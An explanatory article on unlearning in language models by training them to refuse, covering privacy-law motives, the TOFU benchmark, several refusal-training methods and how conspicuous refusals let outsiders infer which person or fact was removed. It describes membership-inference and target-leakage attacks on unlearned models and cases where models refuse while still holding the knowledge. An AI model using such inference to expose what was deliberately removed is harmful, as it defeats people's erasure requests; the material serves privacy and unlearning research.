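# Unlearning by training a model to say "I don't know", and how the refusals can reveal what was removed

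## Unlearning, refusal and membership inference explained

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen data, or of what a model has learned from them, after training has finished. A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. What it has learned from its training text is stored across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts together, so there is no single place to delete it from. Deleting a document from a disk doesn't remove its influence on the weights. One popular remedy is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model further until it replies "I don't know", or something similar, to questions about the unwanted data. This hides the answer, at least from someone who asks directly. But a refusal that looks out of place can show an outsider that somebody wanted that particular answer hidden.

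### Why developers remove data

Research on unlearning began with privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data in some cases. People use this right more than most others, and it has led to many complaints, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators. According to *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority CNIL, the right also applies to any trained model that is not anonymous, and large language models trained on public sources generally are not. A company may refuse a public figure's request to be removed from a large language model because retraining costs so much. But someone whose insurance settlement appears in a model's output has a stronger claim, and the company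 must in principle offer a solution.

Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, imagine a clinical assistant that its developer has altered to suppress the link between a patient and HIV treatment. Suppose the patient is called Jane Roe, and her hospital made the assistant by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further, on the hospital's own notes. She asks the hospital to remove the information about her treatment from the assistant.

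Copyright is another motive. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, and *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites the case as one of the pressures behind unlearning. Developers also want to remove hazardous knowledge. Researchers measure this with WMDP, a set of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that a model should do badly on if the unlearning worked.

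The idea of unlearning fits hazardous knowledge less well than it fits Jane Roe's notes, which are a definite list of documents. Knowledge of bomb-making has no clear boundary, so somebody has to decide how much ordinary chemistry to remove along with it. For this reason, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should use "unlearning" only for deleting a precisely specified set of training data, and should call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. Most of the literature uses the word more loosely, but their objection still matters because a method that only stops a model from talking about something can be mistaken for one that has removed it.

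### Retraining as the standard

The forget set is the data to be removed. The retain set is the data on which the model should behave as before; in the strict definition, it is all the other training data. For the clinical assistant, the forget set might be a few dozen question-answer pairs about Jane Roe's treatment, and the retain set might be the pairs about other patients. A retrained model is one trained from scratch without the forget set. Because it cannot have learned anything from the removed data, researchers usually treat it as the standard for perfect unlearning.

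*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines unlearning precisely by comparing two distributions of models. One contains the models that result from training on all the data and then unlearning some of it, and the other contains the models that result from never training on that data. Unlearning succeeds when the two distributions are identical. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance. The computer draws small batches of data in a different random order each time, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Models trained on different data can also end with similar weights, so comparing the weights of two models is not enough on its own to establish unlearning.

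Retraining from scratch does give the data's owner something like a certificate. However, Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, judges that the method works well for small models but becomes very expensive for large ones. It also requires the developer to still have the training data. The deadline for answering an erasure request adds to the difficulty, since a company normally has one month, with a possible extension of two.

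Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster way to get the same guarantee. They split the training data into separate parts, trained a model on each, and combined the models' predictions. To delete a record, they then had to retrain only the model whose part contained it. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, it was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points, though starting from an already trained model reduced that drop considerably. The developer also has to set up the separate parts and models before training begins, so the method doesn't help someone who already has a finished language model.

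Most work therefore settles for approximate unlearning, in which the altered model only has to come close to the retrained one. Yoon and colleagues write the condition as

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ is the distribution of models after unlearning, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ the distribution of retrained models, and $\tau$ the difference one is willing to tolerate. The distance can compare weights, or it can compare behaviour, meaning the replies that the models give to some range of prompts. For refusals it is behaviour that matters.

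### The usual training objective

In practice a developer takes the finished model and trains it a little more. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the common form of the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The loss $\ell$ rises as the model gives a lower probability to the desired reply. The left-hand term averages this loss over the forget set, where the desired reply $y_f$ is whatever the developer wants the model to say after unlearning. The right-hand term averages it over the retain set, where the desired reply is the old, correct one. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain term counts relative to the forget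 term. If $\lambda$ is small, the model changes readily and may lose abilities that it should keep, while a large $\lambda$ preserves those abilities but the model may not forget. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) uses the same two-part form and describes the leading methods as different choices of forget loss and of $\lambda$.

A developer can set $y_f$ to a refusal, as in refusal training, or to a plausible but different answer. Some methods only lower the probability of the old reply, without specifying a new one.

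The training objective does not include a retrained model, because unlearning is meant to avoid building one. Training therefore moves the model towards the reply the developer chose, which would match a retrained model's reply only by luck. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues class refusal training as a policy about when to abstain, not as unlearning in their sense. Ren and colleagues class it as a suppression method, meaning that the model may still encode the data but responds as if it did not.

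### From "was it in the training data?" to "was it unlearned?"

Membership inference tries to determine whether a given item belonged to a particular set of data used on a model. Originally, that set was the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) starts from the observation that models often behave differently on records they were trained on than on new ones. The attacker trains "shadow models" to imitate the target, using data the attacker controls. Because the attacker knows which records were used to train each shadow model, the shadow models' outputs can serve as labelled examples for training another model to distinguish training records from other records. The attacker then applies that model to the real target's outputs.

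The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models that Google's commercial service had trained on 10,000 retail transactions, and 74% against Amazon's. On hospital discharge records it was over 70%. How much a positive answer reveals depends on the dataset. If researchers trained a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that a woman's record was in the training data reveals that she has the disease. If the data cover every patient of a general hospital, the attacker learns only that she was once a patient there.

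Unlearning can expose the records it removes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested whether an outsider could tell that a record had been in the original model's training data but not in the updated model's. Comparing the two models' outputs often revealed more than the original model's outputs alone. For one decision-tree classifier, the standard membership inference attack on the original model had an area under the curve (AUC) close to 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack that used both models scored 0.89.

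Confirming that a record was unlearned reveals more than confirming that it was in the training data, because it also shows that someone had the record removed. People seldom do that for trivial information. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) makes the related point that forgotten data tend to be more sensitive than the data that remain.

With language models, an item can be in the training data but not the forget set, or in the forget set but not the training data. Every item in the retain set may have been in the training data, though nobody unlearned it. Liu and colleagues note that a forget set need not match the training corpus exactly, since developers sometimes write its questions themselves to represent a topic. A hospital might train its assistant to refuse questions about Jane Roe as a precaution, without knowing whether the model had ever memorised anything about her. An attacker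 who detects the refusal learns that the hospital put her in the forget set, but learns nothing certain about the training data.

### Content leakage and target leakage

Jane Roe's request can lead to two different failures. Content leakage occurs if the assistant still gives out the information it was meant to forget, for instance by naming her drug when a user rephrases the question. Target leakage occurs if an outsider can tell that her treatment was chosen for removal, even if the drug's name never appears. Suppose a user asks which HIV medicine each of fifty patients takes. For forty-nine of them, the assistant names the medicine or says in its usual way that the notes mention none. For Jane Roe, it says, "I'm not able to provide an answer to that." The user still doesn't know which medicine she takes, but has good reason to think she takes one. Au and colleagues make the same point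 about their own example, in which an unusual refusal for the right pair of patient and condition reveals the association the developer meant to hide.

Neither failure implies the other. Before unlearning, the assistant leaks the content but not the target, since it treats Jane Roe like everybody else. After refusal training, it may leak the target but not the content, or both if a rephrased question gets past the refusal. An assistant retrained without her notes would treat her like any stranger, and it might well say "I don't know" too. A refusal therefore reveals the target only if the model would have replied differently to the same question about somebody else.

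Even retraining protects the target only from people who lack the earlier model. In their basic set-up, Chen and colleagues retrained models from scratch, and comparing the models before and after deletion still exposed the deleted records. Shrishak warns European regulators of the same risk from anyone who can query a model before and after unlearning. CNIL sees a similar risk in output filters. It says a company that uses a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights should check whether the filter changes the outputs enough to identify those people, and it prefers general rules against producing personal data.

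How much an outsider can find out also depends on access. An attacker with black-box access sees only a model's outputs. In Shokri and colleagues' experiments, these included a probability for every possible label. Au and colleagues assume the attacker gets less information, only a text reply to each question. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can therefore also inspect the model's intermediate computations, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) explains. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access, while Jane Roe's neighbour, typing into the hospital's website, has only black-box access.

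### TOFU, the common test set

Researchers cannot easily experiment on real people's data, and they cannot be sure where a model learned a fact about a real person. To avoid both problems, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors for *TOFU*, each with 20 question-answer pairs about such things as birthplace, parents' professions, prizes and books. They then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data), and the rest form the retain set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

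The design also reduces the compute needed for a standard of comparison. Instead of retraining a whole language model from scratch, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy on the retain set only. This "retain model" stands in for the retrained model. The shortcut is sound for invented authors, but it is unclear how well results carry over to facts that a model learned in its original training.

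TOFU scores a method on two measures. One is model utility, which tests whether the model keeps the knowledge it should, using questions about the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and the world in general. Each set of questions gets three scores, which are the probability the model gives to the right answer, the overlap between its own reply and the right answer, and a "truth ratio". Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

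Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retain model on the forget set, and it rests on the truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

For a question $q$, the denominator is the probability of a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer, and the numerator is the average probability of five wrong answers $A$ in the same style. The exponents correct for answer length. For example, one fictitious author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer is that she writes romance. A model that retains the information about her assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong ones, so the ratio is low.

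Maini and colleagues compute the ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model, and compare the two collections of values with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and converts it to a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality. A value near 1 means the test does not distinguish the models, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally taken as evidence that they differ. A Llama-2-7B model that had learned about all the authors scored about $2\times10^{-19}$ against its retain model on the largest forget set.

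None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried, including refusal training, reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the smallest forget set. On the larger sets, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable. A model that produces gibberish can pass the test because it gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so forget quality means little unless utility is reported with it. Yoon and colleagues add that several later papers use TOFU without the reference model and count any failure to reproduce the old answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question scores extremely well by that measure.

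The full test can also miss target leakage, because the truth ratio depends on the probabilities of six answers fixed in advance, not on the model's actual reply. In principle, a model could match the retain model on every ratio and still answer each question about a forgotten author with the same conspicuous "I don't know". Au and colleagues found that conventional scores on the forget set do not predict how easily an outsider can discover what is in it.

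## How a model is trained to answer "I don't know"

In the simplest kind of refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model again on the same questions that were used to teach it the unwanted facts, with a refusal in place of each answer. Most later methods try to fix some weakness of this one.

Evelyn Desmet is one of TOFU's invented writers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reproduces a TOFU item that identifies her as the dystopian author born in Brussels on July 28, 1942. A model fine-tuned on her profile would answer the question "Where was author Evelyn Desmet born?" with something like "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels". Suppose a developer wants the model to answer "I don't know" instead and, for simplicity, that every word is one token.

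### Fine-tuning on refusals

Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023), in *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*, applied this approach to LLaMA and GPT-J, two early open models. They named it after the redaction of confidential documents. Their loss is the usual one for training a language model:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$ make up a question followed by a reply, and $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $x_t$. The reply is "I don't know" for a question in the forget set and the correct answer for a retained question.

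The forget set covered five answers, with 16 training questions for each taken from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. To forget Rudyard Kipling, for instance, the model learned to reply "I don't know" when asked who wrote the poem "If". Ishibashi and Shimodaira mixed in 85 retained questions for every 15 refusals, because a model trained on refusals alone often refuses when it should answer. They trained only small additions to the MLP layers, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. LLaMA's accuracy on new questions with the forgotten answers fell from 74% to 7%. They also tried other phrases, such as "I cannot provide an answer", but "I don't know" worked best.

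Maini and colleagues included a similar method in TOFU and called it "preference optimization". The name is misleading. Their objective is

$$L_{\text{idk}}=L(D_r)+L(D_f^{\text{idk}}),$$

where $D_f^{\text{idk}}$ contains the forget-set questions with refusals as their answers, and $L$ is the average loss over the answer tokens. Nothing in it compares a preferred reply with a rejected one. It is ordinary fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers plus a retain loss, or the usual two-part objective with $y_f$ set to a refusal and $\lambda$ set to 1. The name comes from direct preference optimization, which inspired the method. Maini and colleagues tried the real thing as well, but found it unstable and hard to optimise. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, list the TOFU method under the plainer name "IDK fine-tune".

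TOFU's version differs from knowledge sanitization in two details. It uses at most one retained example for each refusal, a much smaller share of retained examples than Ishibashi and Shimodaira use. It also picks each refusal at random from a list of 100 variants of "I do not know the answer". The choice doesn't depend on the question, so the refusals vary in wording but are no more relevant to Desmet or her birthplace.

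The effect on the Desmet question follows from the gradient of the loss. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the target token is $k$, a training step pushes the score of token $j$ by an amount proportional to

$$\mathbf{1}[j=k]-p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the token's current probability and the first term is 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. Say that the model starts its reply with "Evelyn" 98% of the time and with "I" 0.01% of the time. The step pushes "I" up by 0.9999 units and "Evelyn" down by 0.98 units, while other words hardly move. After enough steps the model begins with "I", and "don't know" follows.

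However, this training directly changes only how the reply starts. The refusal doesn't contain the words "Evelyn Desmet was born in", so the loss has no term for the word that follows them, and "Brussels" may remain just as likely there as before. Changes to the shared weights could still affect its probability, but Yuan and colleagues observed that this kind of training has little effect on the probability of the original answers.

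### Lowering the old answer

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does act on the old answer. Developers originally used it to fit a model to human judgements about which of two replies was better. For unlearning, the developer simply declares the refusal $y_{\text{idk}}$ to be the better reply and the original answer $y$ the worse one. In the form given by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the loss is then

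$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before unlearning. The first ratio measures how much more likely the refusal has become since then, and the second measures the same for the original answer. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off as the difference grows. For the Desmet question, training raises the probability of "I don't know" and lowers that of "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels". Unlike simple fine-tuning, it pushes down the probability of every word in the old answer, including "Brussels".

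DPO favours a refusal but does not guarantee one, because the loss depends only on the difference between the change in the refusal's log-probability and the change in the old answer's. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the refusal's log-probability rises by 20 and the old answer's falls by 10, the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.1\times 30=3$. It is also 3 if the refusal stays as unlikely as it was and the old answer's log-probability falls by 30. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model will probably say something other than "I don't know".

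Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, omits the preferred reply. Each forget-set answer counts as a bad reply with no good one beside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO is a gentler form of gradient ascent, an older method that runs training in reverse to raise the loss on the forget set. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the answer's probability at full strength even after the model has stopped giving that answer, which eventually wrecks the model. NPO weakens as the answer becomes less likely. Its gradient is $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$ times that of gradient ascent, where $\rho$ is the ratio in the formula. This multiplier is 1 at the start and about 0.09 once the log-probability of the Desmet answer has fallen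 by 30, with $\beta$ again at 0.1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

NPO lowers the probability of "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels" but doesn't specify what should replace it. The lost probability may shift to "Evelyn Desmet was born in Antwerp", to a refusal or to nonsense.

A case study in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) shows the difference with another TOFU author, Hina Ameen, whose father is an estate agent and whose mother is a doctor. When asked about her parents' professions, a small Llama model unlearned with DPO replied "I'm not sure". The same model unlearned with NPO replied "Theame works as a Consultant", which is garbled and false. This is one question put to one model, so it doesn't show how often each outcome occurs.

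### Protecting the other questions

A model processes "Where was Evelyn Desmet born?" much as it processes the same question about any other writer. Suppose the retain set includes Ingrid Christensen, who was born in Copenhagen according to TOFU. Training that makes "I don't know" more likely for Desmet can also make it more likely for Christensen. The usual retain loss raises the probability of the correct answer about Christensen, but it has no separate term for the refusal.

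Yuan and colleagues therefore added one, called the answer preservation loss. For a retained question $x$ with correct answer $y$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The formula resembles DPO with the roles reversed, so the real answer is the preferred reply and the refusal is the rejected one. It needs no reference model because it compares the two replies under the current weights. The full method, IDK+AP, adds this term to the refusal loss on the forget set. Training therefore makes "I don't know" more probable for Desmet, while for Christensen it makes "Copenhagen" more probable and "I don't know" less so.

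The strength of the second effect varies with need. The gradient carries the weight

$$W=\frac{1}{1+\left(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\right)^{\beta}}.$$

Early in training, the correct answer about Christensen is much more likely than a refusal. If its log-probability is higher by 30 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight is about 0.05 and the term has little effect. The weight rises to 0.5 if refusals spread until both replies are equally likely, and to 0.95 if the refusal's log-probability is higher by 30. The term therefore counteracts refusals more strongly as they become more likely.

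IDK+AP protects Christensen's answer, but its forget loss only fine-tunes the model on refusals and has no term that lowers the probability of "Brussels" after a partial answer. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearners Can Lie* that models trained this way can refuse often while keeping much of the knowledge.

### Redirecting activations

All the losses so far act on the words of the reply. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the activations, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes a prompt. It relies on many models' existing ability to decline questions. For example, if a user asks for the capital of a country whose name is a jumble of symbols, a recent model will usually reply that it doesn't know of such a country. LUNAR moves the activations for forget-set questions towards those that such prompts produce.

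First the developer collects reference prompts that the original model declines to answer. These can be harmful requests, which trigger the model's safety training, or questions about invented things. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 of the latter, about imaginary countries, creatures and laws. The next step is to subtract the average activation on the forget set from the average on the reference prompts, at one chosen layer:

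$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}\mathbf{a}(x)-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}\mathbf{a}(x)$$

Training then minimises two distances, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the original activation and $\mathbf{a}_\theta$ the new one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big\|\mathbf{a}_\theta(x)-(\mathbf{a}(x)+\mathbf{r})\big\|_2+\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big\|\mathbf{a}_\theta(x)-\mathbf{a}(x)\big\|_2$$

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the step. If the forget-set average is $(2,1)$ and the reference average is $(0,4)$, then $\mathbf{r}$ is $(-2,3)$. If the Desmet question's activation is originally $(2.2,0.9)$, adding $\mathbf{r}$ gives a new target of $(0.2,3.9)$, which is close to the activations for prompts that the model declines. The Christensen question's activation should not change.

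The method changes only the weight matrix that produces the output of the MLP in the chosen layer. Because that step is linear, the best weights have an exact formula, although ordinary training takes less computation for large matrices. To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues looked for replies close in meaning to an apology for lacking the information and far from explanations about harm or danger. Without the second condition, a model might decline to reveal Desmet's birthplace on the grounds that the question is unsafe.

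LUNAR makes "I don't know" more likely and "Brussels" less likely only by shifting the model's activations, and it leaves the wording of the refusal to the model. It shifts the activations for every forget-set question by the same vector, so the differences between questions remain, which may explain why the replies still fit what the user asked. In one test, Shen and colleagues asked about the date of a contract between two fictitious companies. After DPO, the model replied "I'm not sure what you're asking". After LUNAR, it said that it could not determine the effective date, and it named both companies.

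### Rewarding refusals

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Models seldom refuse ordinary questions unprompted, so at first there would be no refusals to reward. RULE therefore starts by fine-tuning the model on refusals, much as in TOFU, and then applies reinforcement learning.

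After the first stage the model refuses too widely. The second stage corrects this with boundary questions, which the developer makes by changing the name in a forget-set question and leaving the rest alone. In the original experiments, for example, a question about Stephen King could become one about J.K. Rowling. For Desmet, the boundary question might be "Where was author Ingrid Christensen born?" The reward is

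$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is a refusal}]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ names the subject}], & x\in D_f\\[4pt] \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is not a refusal}]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{overlap}(y,y^*)>\tau], & x\text{ on the boundary.}\end{cases}$$

Here $y^*$ is the original model's reply, and the overlap is the share of wording that appears in both replies in the same order. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts. A program recognises refusals by matching replies against a list of patterns.

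With $\alpha$ at 0.8, a bare "I don't know" about Desmet gets a reward of 0.8. "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels" gets 0.2 because it contains her name. "I'm sorry, I can't help with questions about Evelyn Desmet" gets the full 1, so the best reply under this rule is a refusal that mentions the forgotten person. For Christensen, "Ingrid Christensen was born in Copenhagen" gets 1, while a refusal gets nothing unless its wording happens to overlap with the original answer. A further penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first stage, so that it doesn't stop refusing.

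The reward therefore checks only certain features of the wording and leaves the exact words open. An automated judge rated RULE's replies more than twice as helpful as those from plain refusal training, where "helpful" meant addressing what the user wanted without leaking the answer. Truthfulness and readability were only about 1% higher. RULE needed only 12% of the forget set and a smaller number of synthetic boundary questions.

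### Refusing in the middle of an answer

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, went back to a fixed refusal but changed how the loss measures distance from it. Their method, JensUn, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\parallel Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\parallel M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\parallel M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

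$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The forget loss compares the model's prediction at each position with a distribution $\delta$ that puts all its probability on the desired token:

$$\mathcal{L}_f=\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\sum_{t}\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y^{\text{target}}_{<t})\,\big\|\,\delta_{y^{\text{target}}_t}\big)$$

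The usual loss grows without limit as the desired token becomes less likely. The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, and its gradient is small for tokens that are still very unlikely, so the first updates are small. The retain loss uses the same divergence to keep the model's predictions close to those of the original model, rather than training on the correct answers again.

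Singh and colleagues make the target by repeating "No idea" until it is as long as the original answer, so the six words about Desmet become "No idea No idea No idea". Training on this target makes "No" more likely and "Evelyn" less likely at the start of the reply, and has a similar effect at each later position. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) later found that models trained with JensUn often began a refusal and then continued into something else. One reply started with "No" and turned into "No doubt's lead singer", repeated over and over. This may happen because the target has no natural stopping point.

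Peleg and colleagues' method, JensUn++, bases its refusal on one the original model already gives. They asked each model things it could not know, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a certain day in 1863, and noted how it declined. Llama's refusal was "I am unable to verify this information", while the Mistral model's was "I can't assist with that". They reasoned that a reply the model already gives to unanswerable questions should be easier to train. They then put "Unfortunately," in front, because without it more of the forgotten facts came back after further training on other data.

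JensUn++ also uses prefix-mixing to address the weakness that simple fine-tuning left in the middle of the answer. Half of the training texts are the refusal alone, and the rest start with the first $i$ tokens of the old answer and then switch to the refusal. The probability of each $i$ is proportional to $1/i$, so short prefixes are more common. For Desmet, one text with a prefix is "Evelyn Desmet was born in Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information."

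The forget loss averages over these mixed texts $\tilde y(i)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_f=\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_f}\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\tilde y_{<t}(i))\,\big\|\,\delta_{\tilde y^{\text{idk}}_t(i)}\big)\right]$$

At every position within the old prefix, the desired next token is the first token of the refusal. After the prefix, the desired tokens are the rest of the refusal in order. The model learns to switch to "Unfortunately" if "Evelyn Desmet was born in" is already there, but it doesn't learn to write those words itself. The weights $w_t$ give half of the total to the first token because an error there makes the rest of the reply go wrong.

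When the answer is six words long, the training text reaches the point just before "Brussels" about 7% of the time. At that point, the loss raises the probability of "Unfortunately" and lowers that of "Brussels". Fine-tuning on "I don't know" never does this directly. This matters if a user supplies the start of the answer and asks the model to complete it. JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss during training to balance it against the retain loss.

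*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats forgetting and refusing as separate tasks in models that handle images as well as text. For forgetting, the method applies an NPO-style loss only to the words that carry the secret, which in the Desmet answer would be "Brussels" but not "was born in". The model learns to refuse from a frozen copy of itself that is instructed to treat the information as unavailable. If the model being trained has already written part of the secret, the copy may complete it, so the method removes the secret's tokens from the copy's predictions before the model learns from them. The loss also encourages the model to learn the copy's full range of refusals rather than a single template.

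### Why developers choose refusals

One reason to train a model to say "I don't know" is to control what replaces the old answer. A developer who only makes the old answer less likely cannot predict the replacement. After Peleg and colleagues unlearned four topics in turn from a Llama model, 25% of its replies to forget-set questions were gibberish with NPO, 77% with JensUn and none with JensUn++. JensUn also trained the model towards a refusal, so a refusal target is not enough if it is badly formed.

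The other reason is that an invented answer can do more harm than "I don't know". Ishibashi and Shimodaira give the example of a model that stops revealing John Smith's address at 1234 Oak Street and instead gives 9876 Main Street, where somebody else may live. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, one unlearned model made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of serious heart risks. When Peleg and colleagues asked about a real singer's personal crisis, a model trained with NPO invented a sexual scandal.

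Yuan and colleagues add that if the model gives false but plausible details about the person who requested the removal, other people may believe and repeat them. She may then have to reveal the truth to correct the record, which defeats the purpose of her request. She also cannot tell whether the errors come from the unlearning or from the model's ordinary mistakes, and the developer may face a legal dispute over it.

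A retrained model also invents answers. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o check the replies of TOFU's retain model, which was not trained on the forgotten authors, and it judged 74% of the replies to be hallucinations. Shen and colleagues describe a retrained model as openly saying that it cannot answer, but in their own contract example the retrained model made up a date. A model that always declines is therefore easy to tell apart from one that was never trained on the data. Yuan and colleagues still recommend refusals, because they consider invented answers riskier than behaving differently from the retrained model.

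## Why a template refusal can reveal what was removed

An outsider who has never seen a retrained model can still reason from an "I don't know" back to the removal:

1. A model whose training data lack a fact often invents an answer, and declines only some of the time.
2. After refusal training, a model declines nearly every question about the forgotten subject, often in the same few words.
3. The same model still answers similar questions about other people, because the retain loss trained it to.
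4. A run of refusals about one person, among good answers about her peers, is therefore much more likely if somebody intervened than if nobody did.

The outsider needs only a sense of how the model usually replies, not the original model, the weights or the hidden answer. They can even compare its answers about a single person. Au and colleagues assume that a forgotten subject also appears in the retain set, because unlearning usually removes a person's private details and leaves the public ones. If a model can list Desmet's novels and prizes but answers "I don't know" when asked where she was born, it is harder to believe that it was never trained on text about her.

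The argument is weakest for models that readily admit ignorance, the behavior that LUNAR exploits. For such a model, "I don't know" is an ordinary reply to a question about an obscure person, so it looks odd only if the outsider has some reason to expect an answer.

### Canned replies compared with a retrained model's

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a template reply is from what a retrained model would say. The paper's method, ECO, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A classifier looks for questions about the forgotten subject, and the software distorts the numerical form of those questions so that the model replies as if it lacked the information.

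This invites an obvious objection. If the classifier is that good, the developer could skip the distortion and return a canned "I don't know". Liu and colleagues agree that this would keep the answer hidden, but it fails their definition of unlearning, which compares the altered model $\theta_u$ with a retrained model $\theta_r$:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(h(x;\theta_u))]}{\mathbb{E}[m(h(x;\theta_r))]}\approx 1$$

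Here $h(x;\theta)$ is a model's output for the question $x$, and $m$ is any score of that output. The two models' average scores should be about equal, both on the forget set and elsewhere. For TOFU, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the reply in the same order. The last column below shows each score divided by the retrained model's score.

| Source of the replies | ROUGE-L | Ratio to retrained model |
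|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.974 | 2.46 |
| Retrained model | 0.395 | 1 |
| ECO | 0.307 | 0.78 |
| Template replies | 0.021 | 0.05 |

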